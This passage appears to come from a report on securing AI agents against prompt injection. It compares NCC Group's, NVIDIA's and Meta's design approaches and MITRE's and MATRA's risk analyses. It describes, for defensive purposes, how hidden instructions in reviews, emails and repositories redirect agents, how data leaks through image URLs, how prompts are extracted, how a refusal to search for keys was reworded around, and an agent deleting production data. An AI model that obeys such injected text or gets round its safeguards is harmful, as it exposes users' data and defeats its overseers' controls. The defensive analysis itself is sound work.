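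OpenAI's solution is to give the agent authority only for the task at hand and to require independent approval for new commitments but not for routine invoices. This depends on something recognising new commitments. If the model has to do that, it can miss one, or an attacker can manipulate it into doing so. OpenAI allows a second model to flag doubtful cases, but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Code can recognise new commitments if renewals use a different tool from invoices. If both use the same payment function, as they seem to in the example, it is much harder for code to tell them apart.

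The coding-agent example has clearer boundaries. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository's parser, the component that interprets structured text. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for someone to review. The repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test.

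The low-trust input is the repository text, and the consequential effect would be compromised code in production. Several controls lie between them. Rules on dependencies and on the repository block the package and the change to the test. The agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. Limits on outgoing network traffic help contain the attempt, and logs help the company investigate it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the worst effect it can complete is a bad draft.

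Code can apply the rules here because it only has to detect an unapproved package or an attempt to merge, not judge whether the agent's reasoning was sound. The draft still needs a careful reviewer, since a harmful change may look like an ordinary fix.

### What NIST heard about agent security

OpenAI's guide refers readers to a summary from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had asked for comments on agent security in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about them hold back adoption. Commenters also agreed that the basic principles of cyber-security still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and standards.

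*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's independent reading of the same comments, found that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks and not build a new one for agents. Amazon and Microsoft shared this position. Commenters ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat and judged defences inside the model insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called for combining deterministic controls with defences that use a model's reasoning in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). It also said there were significant gaps in the guidance on giving agents access to tools.

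Many of these commenters sell agents or agent platforms, so they have an interest in rules that build on what they already do. Their agreement on prompt injection deserves more weight because it counts against their own products.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) covers a threat that catalogues of attacks leave out. In these incidents, an agent takes significant actions that violate its operator's policies or controls without being told to by the operator or an attacker.

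### Ranking threats and combining them

Critics say that catalogues list threats without ranking them. Microsoft's own course on the subject, as Class Central's *Threat modeling security fundamentals* describes it, warns students that threat modelling "doesn't prioritize them for you". A general list could hardly do so, because whether a feature is a threat depends on the system. The very long list in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) includes undo functions because they keep copies of data that users believe they have deleted, but PocketOS needed an undo function and lacked one. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) makes a more modest case for catalogues, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

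People who know the system have to rank its threats, and OpenClaw's ranking shows how rough the result can be. Its maintainers rank 13 of the 22 threats they list. They give both credential theft by a malicious skill and the running of an attacker's commands medium likelihood and critical impact, but rate one as a critical risk and the other as high. They leave the threat to tool arguments out of the ranking, even though they call its remaining risk high.

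In its investigation of four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026, MITRE (2026) instead records whether attackers have used a technique or researchers have only demonstrated it, and treats this as a proxy for likelihood. This is firmer evidence than a guess, but a technique that nobody has tried yet will look safer than it is.

The more serious gap is in how threats combine. *MCPThreatHive* objects that OWASP's lists do not address what happens when an agent uses several tools together. In one of MITRE's cases, a single click on a malicious link let an attacker change OpenClaw's configuration, turn off the requirement for user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the host machine. Listed separately, human approval and the sandbox would each have looked like sound controls, but both depended on settings the attacker could change. MITRE graphed its cases to find the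 techniques attackers rely on most. One was changing the agent's configuration, for which MITRE lists the mitigations as "Still Under Investigation".

OpenClaw's threat model describes three attack chains but reports no tests of them. The chains also omit an attack that researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated, in which a web page plants instructions that persist in the agent's later prompts, and the attacker then sends the agent commands from a remote server.

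*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to rank combinations and applies it to OpenClaw. In the example, a developer runs a booking platform and lets the agent answer support email. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to obtain other customers' records. The attacker has to redirect the model and get the data out, and can do each in several ways.

For each of the two parts of the attack, the researchers take the likelihood of the easiest route, because an attacker will choose it. They then multiply the lower of the two likelihoods by the impact, because the attack fails if either part fails. With low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, the unprotected agent scores 3 × 3 = 9, or very high.

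A sandbox without network access stops the agent from sending data out by running a command. The score remains 9, because OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the sandbox and Telegram automatically fetches images from URLs in the agent's replies, much as the browser did for Copilot. Adding a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites URLs carrying data closes those routes. The likelihood of getting data out then falls to 1 and the score to 3, which is moderate. The likelihood of a successful injection stays high, because the agent's job is to read customers' email.

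The same method also applies to risks that don't involve an attacker. In another scenario, the model writes a faulty database command during a routine request and corrupts the booking records. Giving the agent read-only access lowers that risk from 6 to 3.

These scores rest on expert judgement, and Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only the easiest route can understate the risk when there are several moderate ones. They suggest using attack tests or operating logs to improve the estimates. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) collected such data by attacking an NVIDIA research assistant with and without defences. They released 10,796 recorded runs, which include the steps between input and output. They argue that CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, is not enough for agents because untrusted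 data that enters through one component can cause harm in another.

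## NCC Group's method: treating the model as an attacker

To score OpenClaw's risks, Van hamme and colleagues had to judge how likely the model was to obey an injection. NCC Group, a consultancy that tests companies' security by attacking their systems, avoids that judgement by assuming the model is already hostile. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) introduced this method as Models-As-Threat-Actors.

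David Brauchler, who leads NCC Group's work on AI security, gives an AI model three roles in a threat model. It is an asset, since attackers may want its training data, the secrets in its prompt or its computing power. It can be a control, when people rely on it to spot danger. It is also a possible attacker, because anyone whose text reaches it may be able to steer it. The model should therefore have no access that its designer would deny to an attacker.

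### An attacker in the model's place

Brauchler starts from a simplified application in which a user interface passes requests to a backend, which fetches protected data for users. The interface also forwards users' text to a language model, which can send its own requests to the backend. A check in the user interface therefore covers only one of the two routes to the data.

The analyst replaces the model with an attacker and looks at what that attacker could reach. Since the attacker is already past the user interface, anything the backend hands over without further checks is lost. Brauchler advises developers to protect backend functions as if the public could call them, even when only the model can. He works through four attacks on the application:

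- **Privileged access.** The model can read data that the interface would refuse to show. A model that compares financial records, for example, may have access to several customers' accounts, and one customer may be able to get another's records out of it.
- **Response poisoning.** The model reads material that many people can write, such as a forum thread it has to summarise. An attacker's post then changes what the model tells other users.
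- **Poisoned training data.** The attacker corrupts the material from which the model learns. Hostile users did this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which then produced offensive replies to other people.
- **Asset compromise.** The attacker goes after what the model itself holds, including secrets in its prompt, the functions it can call and the hardware it runs on.

Hiding the model's output does not protect a secret in its prompt. Brauchler imagines a service where users submit jokes and learn only whether the model rated them funny. An attacker can add an instruction to answer "funny" if the hidden prompt begins with a letter from A to M, then reconstruct the prompt one letter at a time by repeating such questions. Brauchler also has little faith in watchdog models, which check another model's input and output for signs of attack, because a determined attacker can word requests to get past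 them.

The method also helps guard against accidents. If PocketOS had imagined an attacker in place of its coding agent, it would have had a reason to search the agent's files for keys. Brauchler gives the example of a factory where a model halts production when it detects a danger to life. He would keep the model but add fixed checks for conditions known to be dangerous, so that the machines stop even if the model fails to react. To limit needless shutdowns, he suggests adjusting the model until false alarms are rare enough to tolerate.

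In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Brauchler also offered a narrower version, in which the analyst replaces a model with an attacker only where the model receives untrusted data. This version is more precise about injection but, like Dongol's monitor, would have missed the PocketOS deletion.

### Trust follows the data

The rule is workable only if the designer specifies who the attacker is. Otherwise the model would have nothing to do, since nobody would knowingly give an attacker any access. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, which followed in early 2025, defines the attacker as whoever wrote the least trusted text in the prompt. If a prompt combines the developer's instructions, a customer's question and public product reviews, the model should be able to do only what a stranger who posts a review could do.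 The version of least privilege that David C passes on leads to the same result.

Ordinary software gives permissions to a user, who keeps them for the whole session. A model's permissions would have to change with the contents of each prompt, which Brauchler calls dynamic capability shifting. His slides show a model with tools for rebooting a server, buying a product and summarising a profile. While the prompt holds only the developer's text, the model could have all three. The software should withdraw the reboot tool once the prompt includes a customer's text, and the purchase tool as well once it includes a stranger's.

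Pollution also passes from one model to the next. A malicious review can make a model write an injection into its own summary. If the software keeps that summary in the conversation, the model reads the injection again at every later turn. NCC Group concludes that a model trusted with sensitive actions must never receive the output of a model that has read untrusted text. Rich Harang of NVIDIA made the same point at the same conference, saying "Once tainted, always untrusted", according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025).

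This rule assumes the worst case because the designer cannot know in advance which hostile review will succeed. A model may well summarise such a review properly, and Ye and colleagues found that plain injected commands rarely worked. Moving the text to a less authoritative part of the prompt helps only somewhat. NCC Group's *Annual Cyber Security Research Report 2025* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Helia Estévez tested identical injections on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. They worked 92 per cent of the time in the assistant's role, 86 per cent in the system role and 52 per cent in the user role, though these figures are a poor guide to current models.

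Session tokens, which websites already use to recognise logged-in users, can solve part of the access problem. When the model calls a function, the backend can attach the user's token, so that the usual checks on that user's requests also apply to the model's. The model never sees the token. Code can also fill in the account number, so that an injection cannot substitute someone else's. NCC Group prefers attaching the token to writing special checks for the model's calls, because a developer who forgets a special check leaves the function open, whereas a call without a token fails.

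Session tokens prevent a customer from using the model to read other customers' records. But they don't stop a stranger's review from causing the model to spend the customer's money, because the customer is allowed to buy things. The designer has to prevent this by ensuring that a model that has read the review can't call the purchase function.

To find such paths, Brauchler draws a grid of sources and sinks. A source is any system whose output enters a model's prompt, and a sink is anything that uses the model's output, such as a function or another program. In his example, a customer's profile is harmless in replies to that customer, but dangerous if it can influence a tool that writes the system's internal configuration. Text from a shared document database is dangerous even in replies, because it can poison the conversation. The text can also leak the conversation if the interface displays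 formatting, as happened with Copilot. The analyst looks for a source that an attacker can write to and a sink that the same attacker could not otherwise reach.

### Dividing the work between models

NCC Group compares a model to an overconfident intern with access to their employer's accounts. A manager asks the intern to collect a payment from a dishonest company, and the company talks the intern into sending it money instead. Better training makes this less likely, but NCC Group prefers to have a comptroller carry out all transfers and to keep the company's messages away from the intern. The intern still works out what needs doing and who should do it.

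Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, published in March 2025, describes three ways to build software along these lines. Instead of a single model that can do everything, each uses several narrower instances or one instance whose tools change with the task. Ordinary code passes data between the instances.

| Architecture | Component | What it can see | What it can call |
|---|---|---|---|
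| Gatekeeper | User-facing model | The user's requests, with placeholders for untrusted content | Sensitive functions, such as purchases |
| | Data-facing model | Untrusted content | Nothing, or only functions that are not sensitive |
| Orchestration tree | Root orchestrator | The user's request and a list of recently used leaves | Branches and leaves |
| | Branch | Data from the root, and data trusted within its own area | Its own leaves |
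| | Leaf | Data from the root and its own branch, and whatever its task requires | One function, or a few closely related ones |
| State machine | Model in its current state | The user's input and the data for that state | Only the functions of that state |

### The gatekeeper and a malicious review

Brauchler's example for the gatekeeper is a shopping assistant that can summarise product reviews and also buy products. A customer asks what other people think of a product:

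1. The user-facing model requests a summary by writing a function call.
2. The backend fetches the reviews and gives them to the data-facing model, which has no access to purchases.
3. The data-facing model writes a summary and returns it to the backend.
4. The backend shows the summary to the customer. In the user-facing model's copy of the conversation, it puts only a placeholder where the summary would be.

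Suppose one review contains an instruction to order something expensive. The model that reads the review has no purchase function, and the model with the purchase function never reads the review or the summary, so the injection can at worst corrupt the summary. Both instances can run on the same underlying model because only their prompts and tools need to differ. Brauchler had proposed this division in 2024, calling the two instances the "code model" and the "data model". Other designers call it the dual-model pattern.

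A compromised summary can still persuade the customer to buy a bad product. The backend also has to display it as plain text, for the same reason as the ticket summary. The assistant becomes less helpful in conversation too, because the user-facing model cannot read the summary. If the customer asks whether any reviewer mentioned battery life, that model has to send the question back to the data-facing model.

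The main weakness is that the design depends on keeping untrusted text out of the user-facing model. If a developer puts even one field that strangers can write, such as a product title, into that model's prompt, an attacker can again use every function the model can call, and the design is no safer than a single model. Brauchler considers the gatekeeper probably the easiest of the three designs to build. It suits an assistant that mostly acts on its user's instructions and sometimes reads outside text.

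### Orchestration trees

An orchestration tree has a separate model instance for each kind of task. The root orchestrator reads the user's request and chooses a leaf instance to handle it. The leaf's output goes to the user without passing back through the root. One leaf might interpret weather data, and another might change the user's account name and date of birth. All of a leaf's functions should work with data of the same level of trust. A leaf that reads text from the public, for instance, should not also be able to edit fields that only the user may change.

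Sometimes the root cannot choose a leaf without more information. For example, a company with several kinds of product may need to read a service description to decide which leaf should handle a request. The designer can then add a branch between the root and the leaves to read the description. If the description contains an injection, the attacker controls that branch and its leaves but not the rest of the tree, because data flows only outwards, from the root to the branches and from both to the leaves.

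The root is a single point of failure, like the user-facing model in a gatekeeper. When one leaf needs another's output, the developer has to make an exception and check that the leaf producing the output has read nothing that the leaf receiving it should not trust. This check must be repeated whenever either leaf changes. The tree therefore suits products with many separate tasks better than products whose tasks constantly use each other's output.

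### State machines

In a state machine, the application is always in one of several states, and each state gives the model only the functions it needs there. A conversation starts in a general state. When the user asks about the weather, the application moves to a state where the model can call a weather function but cannot reach the payroll system. Most states have a route back to the general state, because users change their minds.

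An attacker could use an injection to try to move the application into a more powerful state. Brauchler's simplest defence is to show the model only the user's own words when it chooses the next state. A looser version lets a function's output influence the choice, but gives each sensitive operation its own state, in which the model sees none of the earlier output and the application waits for new input from the user. A malicious review could then bring the customer to the purchase state but could not complete the purchase. A designer can also build each state as an orchestration tree.

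Brauchler has seen state machines succeed in mature products, and recommends them for products with many loosely related functions, such as IT support agents. They work best when the developers know in advance what users will want to do. Large state machines are hard to debug, and users who cannot see how the states connect get frustrated when the assistant is in a state that doesn't support what they want to do.

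### Passing values between trust zones

Under the separation described so far, the model that buys raincoats receives no information from the model that reads about them, so the customer has to copy every detail from one to the other. In his Black Hat talk, Brauchler used this case to show how a small amount of information can pass between the models safely.

He began with what he called a "disaster application", a single model with functions for checking the weather, buying products and deleting accounts. The user asks about the weather, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. The model can follow that instruction because it also has the function for buying products.

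In the repaired version, one model reads the weather and the reviews, and a trusted model handles purchases and accounts. The customer hears that storms are coming and asks for a raincoat. The reading model recommends coat number 33 from the reviews. The trusted model receives that identifier but none of the review text. When the customer says to buy the coat, the trusted model uses the identifier to select it, and the application asks the customer to confirm.

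Brauchler calls the types of value that can cross this way "safe". They include numbers, choices from a predefined list, and structured objects without free text. The number 33, unlike a sentence, cannot carry an instruction. The backend must check the type with fixed code. If it relied on a model to check the type, or on the reading model's own label, an attacker could pass off an injection as a number.

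A value can have the right type and still be wrong. In Brauchler's example, a model reads a product description and suggests how many the customer should buy. A malicious description can change that number, so he wants the customer to confirm it. A developer could also set a maximum in code. Brauchler's lists may also contain functions for the trusted model to call. These lists need special care because an attacker who controls the reading model can choose any function on them.

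Safe types are also less effective at keeping data secret than at limiting an attacker's control. The joke service answered only "funny" or "unfunny", but the attacker in Brauchler's hypothetical example still used it to extract a hidden prompt. The reading model could leak private data in a similar way if it held any and an attacker could observe many of the values it returned.

Brauchler's position on private data seems to have become stricter during 2025. In March he considered it safe for a model exposed to untrusted data to receive sensitive information about the user, provided the model could not write anything. In his August slides, he wrote that exposed models should neither read nor write sensitive resources. The Copilot leak, which needed no tool for sending messages, supports the stricter rule.

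Some tasks fit neither arrangement. The support assistant has to understand a customer's complaint to answer it, and a category chosen from a list may not give it enough information to write a useful reply. For such tasks, NCC Group falls back on human confirmation through a button or similar control that works independently of the agent. One of Brauchler's slides shows how this can fail when the user approves what looks like a friend request and the agent transfers money. The confirmation message therefore has to describe the call that the software is about to run, and code should generate the message from that call.

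### What NCC Group found at its clients

At Black Hat, Brauchler argued that companies rely almost entirely on guardrails, the filters that look for harmful prompts and answers. He compared this to an imaginary history of the web in which developers relied almost entirely on firewalls that filter suspicious requests. The attacks he described from client work included running code inside an internal cloud environment, taking control of administrators' sessions and extracting administrator passwords through an assistant's document search.

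Brauchler explained the password case to CSO, a magazine for security managers. The client had given its assistant access to all of the organisation's data, without labelling the data by trust level or limiting what each user could obtain. The testers could ask the assistant for the passwords directly, without anyone else planting an injection. Ordinary access control on the search would have prevented this, which fits Brauchler's view that AI systems mostly need familiar security principles applied in new places.

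He also told CSO that almost every AI system NCC Group had assessed was vulnerable. But the firm sells such assessments, and its clients are not a random sample of companies. It bases its advice on "dozens" of applications, which it does not name. It has not published tests of the same application before and after a redesign, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much protection each architecture adds or how much it reduces the application's usefulness.

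In his summary of *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) nevertheless promises patterns that "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks". This is too strong if it covers everything an injection can do, since a malicious review still spoils the model's summary. The claim is much more plausible if it covers only actions, because a model without a purchase function cannot buy anything, however persuasive the review. This follows from the design, so no client data is needed to show it.

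Evidence from outside NCC Group also supports the case against relying on guardrails. At the same conference, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity asked the coding agent Cursor to search for secret keys, and it refused. According to SC Media, it complied when she asked for "apples" and defined an apple by the opening characters of a common kind of login token. A reading model without access to the keys cannot reveal them, so their safety does not depend on a filter recognising every such rewording.

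In April 2026 Brauchler was still warning companies against giving one highly capable agent every task. Underhill (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, reports that he now recommends "gated" agents, each with limited privileges and a sandbox. Code converts each agent's output to validated types before a more trusted component uses it. According to the interview, companies may not be able to trace every piece of data to its exact source, which makes it difficult to tie an agent's powers to the origin of its data. A company that cannot tell who wrote a document has to treat it as untrusted, so its agents lose tools that they could safely have kept.

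## NVIDIA's autonomy levels and Meta's Rule of Two

NCC Group's method depends on knowing which text can reach which function. In a short program, a developer can learn this by reading the code, but when a model picks its own steps, nobody knows them in advance. NVIDIA grades systems by how much control the model has over those steps, because that determines how hard the systems are to analyse. Meta's rule counts what an agent can do within one session, regardless of the steps it takes.

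### Four levels of autonomy

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* numbers the levels from 0 to 3 and recommends controls for each. The examples below apply them to the ticket assistant.

| Level | How the system chooses its steps | Example | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: inference API | One request leads to one call to one model | An employee asks a model to reword a sentence | Ordinary API security |
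| 1: deterministic system | Several calls run in an order that neither the user's input nor the model's output can change | Code fetches a ticket, a model summarises it and another translates the summary | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data stays out of sensitive tools |
| 2: weakly autonomous system | The model chooses between branches at fixed points, and no branch leads back to an earlier step | A model sorts the ticket into a category, and each category has its own steps | List the data flows, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |
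| 3: fully autonomous system | The model decides whether, when and how to use tools, can revise its plan, and decides when to stop | The model searches, opens links and replies as it sees fit | Trace untrusted data while the agent runs, always clean it, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |

### Counting the paths

An execution path is the sequence of steps a system takes in one run. If the ticket assistant always fetches the ticket, summarises it and saves the summary, it has one path. A reviewer can then check what the assistant will do with every ticket by checking those three steps.

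Now suppose the model first sorts each ticket as billing, delivery or technical, and then decides whether to look up an earlier order. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 paths. The reviewer can draw all six and see, for instance, that only the two billing paths touch payment records. Five decision points with three options each would give 3⁵ = 243 paths, which are too many to draw comfortably, but a script could easily list them.

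At Level 3, the model might choose between searching records, opening a link and replying, and then choose again after each result. With three options at each step, there are 3ⁿ possible sequences of n calls, which is 9 for two calls, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. These figures don't include variations in the search terms or addresses that the model supplies.

The list also has no end unless the software limits the number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents stuck in endless loops, warns that such limits may be missing, disabled or only partly applied. It also assumes an attacker who can keep the agent repeating itself by writing a document or causing an error. The attacker may then influence the path's length as well as where it goes.

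Any tool in a loop may follow any other, so a reviewer can still conclude, without listing the loop's paths, that hostile text entering at one step could affect every later step. But this is true of almost every loop, so it does little to distinguish a risky design from a sound one.

When a reviewer can see the whole path, the fix may be simple: NVIDIA finds that reordering the steps is often enough at Level 1. Suppose a nightly program summarises trade news from the web and then drafts an order for new stock, with the summary still in the prompt. A hostile web page could change what the program orders. Drafting the order before fetching the news prevents this.

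### Tool risk and boundary difficulty

A higher autonomy level does not in itself mean higher risk. NVIDIA's early work on securing agents suggested that most of the risk lies in their tools. NVIDIA treats a tool as potentially sensitive if it acts with a user's delegated authority or changes something physical. Tools that buy products, send emails or set a thermostat all qualify. If an agent has no such tool, an attacker who manipulates the model can mostly only misinform people, however complicated the system is.

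NVIDIA therefore assesses the tools separately from the difficulty of drawing a boundary around untrusted data. It contrasts this approach with smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, whose scale combines the two into one quick grade. A fixed workflow can safely include a payment tool if no outside text can reach that tool. An agent that chooses all its own steps may also be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and its output is checked before anyone uses it. Systems that choose their own steps and have sensitive tools need the most analysis.

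The assessment can go wrong if a team overlooks a tool, such as Copilot's display of images. In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, NVIDIA security specialists Lynch and Harang (2025) warn that developers probably have more tools than they think. They also advise using as little autonomy as possible, which fits NVIDIA's view of risk because a simpler system is easier to check even when its tools are just as dangerous.

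A low autonomy level can also be falsely reassuring. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes an attack on a Level 1 application that uses a company's documents to answer questions and also collects posts from a public developer forum. An attacker hides instructions in a post. Later, the application adds that post to the prompt, along with internal documents, to answer another user's question. The model writes the documents' contents into a web address, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker when it displays the answer.

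The model in this example never chose a tool, and the application had only one path. NVIDIA's main fix is to process forum posts and internal documents in separate model calls, so the model reading the hostile post has nothing confidential to leak. The application's low autonomy level made this fix easy to find but did not prevent the leak.

### Taint tracing over a session

For systems with loops, NVIDIA recommends taint tracing. The software marks a run as soon as untrusted data enters it, and from then on it either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise each use. In its simplest form, this takes one yes-or-no value, stored where the model cannot change it. In the loop version of the ticket assistant, it would work like this:

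1. The session starts without the mark, because the prompt contains only the developer's instructions and the employee's request.
2. The agent reads a ticket. The ticket tool returns text from the public, so the software sets the mark.
3. The agent asks to send a reply. The software sees the mark and holds the reply until the employee approves it.
4. The mark stays for the rest of the session, even if the ticket looked harmless.

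NVIDIA calls taint tracing at Level 3 "almost intractable" in the general case but still recommends it at that level. The two statements are compatible if the difficulty is in working out every possible route before the agent runs, because during the run the software only has to follow the route the agent takes.

Dongol's monitor is a strict version of this control because it withdraws tools permanently. Both work best when some runs go a while without reading untrusted text. A coding agent that mostly handles its company's own files could do a lot of work before the software marked it. The ticket assistant reads a stranger's text almost immediately, so the employee would have to approve nearly every sensitive action. Systems that label individual values can be more selective.

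The mark also has to persist after the session ends. Otherwise, an agent in a marked session could save a note containing an attacker's text, and a later session could read that note as trusted. NVIDIA treats everything downstream of untrusted data as untrusted, including tool outputs, so saved notes and files would need their own marks.

For Level 3 systems, NVIDIA recommends requiring manual approval for every potentially sensitive tool if a team can neither clean the data nor trace it. Code that cleans the data can easily remove the invisible characters that hid the instructions in the forum post, but it cannot reliably detect an instruction written as an ordinary sentence.

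### The lethal trifecta

Meta's Rule of Two grew out of the lethal trifecta, the list used to explain the Jira attack. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the trifecta as private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together allow data theft.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists 17 cases of such attacks on products since April 2023, including the Copilot leak. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes don't help users who combine tools from different suppliers, because the dangerous combination may exist only on their own machines. A mail tool can supply both private data and a stranger's instructions, and a separate web tool can send the data out.

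A single tool can also be enough to leak private data. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol let an agent read private code as well as public issues, which anyone can file. The agent could also create pull requests, which could expose private data. The ways data can leak are hard to list completely, because a tool can send data out by making any web request, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click.

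The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out lacks one of Willison's three properties, but it could still do serious damage by following an injected instruction to delete a customer's records.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the list to cover such damage. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

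- It can process untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database record or a setting. If a task needs all three properties, the agent has to start a new session with an empty prompt or work under supervision, which can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as provisional, until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse injections.

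The name and form of Meta's Rule of Two come from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In *Chromium Docs*, Willison (2025) quotes the project's 2019 guideline that code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser developer can often meet the rule by writing the code in a safer language.

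An agent's developer has no such option, because every current language model can misread data as instructions. Applied strictly, Chromium's rule would force the developer to choose between untrusted input and high privilege. Meta splits privilege into access and the power to act, and lets an agent combine either one with untrusted input. This permits many more products, but it is safe only if an agent can do little harm with just one kind of privilege.

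### Email-Bot's three pairs

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them back. The designer can stop this by removing any one of the three properties.

| What Email-Bot keeps | Restriction | What happens to the attack |
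|---|---|---|
| Sensitive access and the power to act | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
| Untrusted input and the power to act | It has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment | The model may obey, but has nothing valuable to send |
| Untrusted input and sensitive access | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The model may obey, but the message does not reach the attacker |

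An email assistant that reads only friends' mail ignores new customers, and it still takes in untrusted text if a friend forwards a hostile newsletter or an attacker takes over a friend's account. Removing access to sensitive data prevents its theft, but an email assistant that cannot see the user's mail is of little use outside testing.

Most users would probably want the version that reads everything and has limits on sending. The list of trusted recipients is the weaker of its two limits. Meta mentions that an attacker might make the bot send phishing messages to the user's friends, who are likely to be on that list. The list alone would let those messages through, but checking each draft could stop them. With either limit, the software also has to block automatic image requests in the bot's answers, or data could leak as it did from Copilot.

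Meta applies the rule to three other imaginary agents, including a travel assistant and a research assistant. The travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's personal details, so a person confirms every booking or payment. It may open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, because an address it wrote itself could contain a passport number. The research assistant browses freely, but it runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins.

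The third agent writes and runs code inside a company, with access to some production systems. Meta would have it filter everything it reads by author, and have people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. This requires knowing who wrote each piece of data, and Brauchler doubts that companies can always know.

### Switching pairs within a session

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In its example, an agent first browses the internet and can communicate but cannot access internal systems. The software then disables communication and opens the internal systems to it, so the agent never has all three properties at once.

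This switch can go in only one direction. Software can remove a tool, but the web pages the agent has read stay in its prompt. Once the prompt also contains internal data, restoring communication would allow an instruction on one of those pages to make the agent send that data out.

Meta leaves readers to work out other safe switches from the principle that an attack must never complete the whole chain. For example, an agent that has been editing private files with permission to send mail could start reading a web page if the software first removes its power to send or change anything. But once an agent has read a hostile page, closing its browser does not make its input clean again. It needs a new session, which should receive only safe types of value from the old one, such as the number in Brauchler's raincoat example.

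### Is every pair safe?

Meta's original diagram marked the overlap between any two properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule for adding changes of state to his trifecta and called it the best practical advice then available. In an update, he objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. An exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

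Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without such access can change things and communicate freely, but it can't touch systems that matter to its user's security. It might run in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's definition resolves the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a team has to decide which systems matter before it can count an agent's properties. The definition also covers only the agent's own user. A hostile page could still make a research assistant without logins post spam through forms on other people's websites. Meta lists the spread of spam, excessive privileges and agents' mistakes among the threats that the rule does not adequately address.

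The Rule of Two does not cover agents' mistakes, and the PocketOS deletion shows how much that leaves out. The coding agent had sensitive access and the power to act but had read no untrusted text, so the rule would have let it work unsupervised. Meta's hypothetical coding agent has the same two properties. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replaces it, and least privilege would have kept the production key away from the PocketOS agent.

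Agents that combine untrusted input with sensitive access can still mislead people. Lynch and Harang describe an attack in which a poisoned document makes Copilot ask the user to type an email address and password into the chat. Copilot then shows what looks like a link to the company's payroll site, but the link leads to the attacker's site and contains the password in its URL. Clicking it sends the password to the attacker, even though the agent has sent nothing itself. Willison's definition counts a clickable link as a way to communicate. A designer who counts only the tools that send messages would miss the link and conclude that the agent complies with the Rule of Two.

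### Blind approval and tasks that need all three

Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. An agent whose user approves everything effectively has all three properties. This worry is realistic because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts.

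Meta says following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically". This is true when code removes a tool or enforces a list of recipients, but not when safety depends on a person reading a draft carefully. Meta also hopes oversight agents will eventually be able to give the approvals. Another model would then be the final check, and Brauchler's objection to watchdog models would apply.

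Much ordinary office work needs all three properties. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email, customer support and two work-tracking systems. Instructions planted in any of these could make the agent extract data from all the others. A support assistant also needs all three properties, because it has to read customers' messages, look up their records and write back. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

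Removing an agent's ability to send data out is often the least disruptive compromise. Willison (2026), discussing ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, considers this ability by far the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making a system much less useful. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, with the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI also switches off some features entirely because it cannot give strong guarantees for them.

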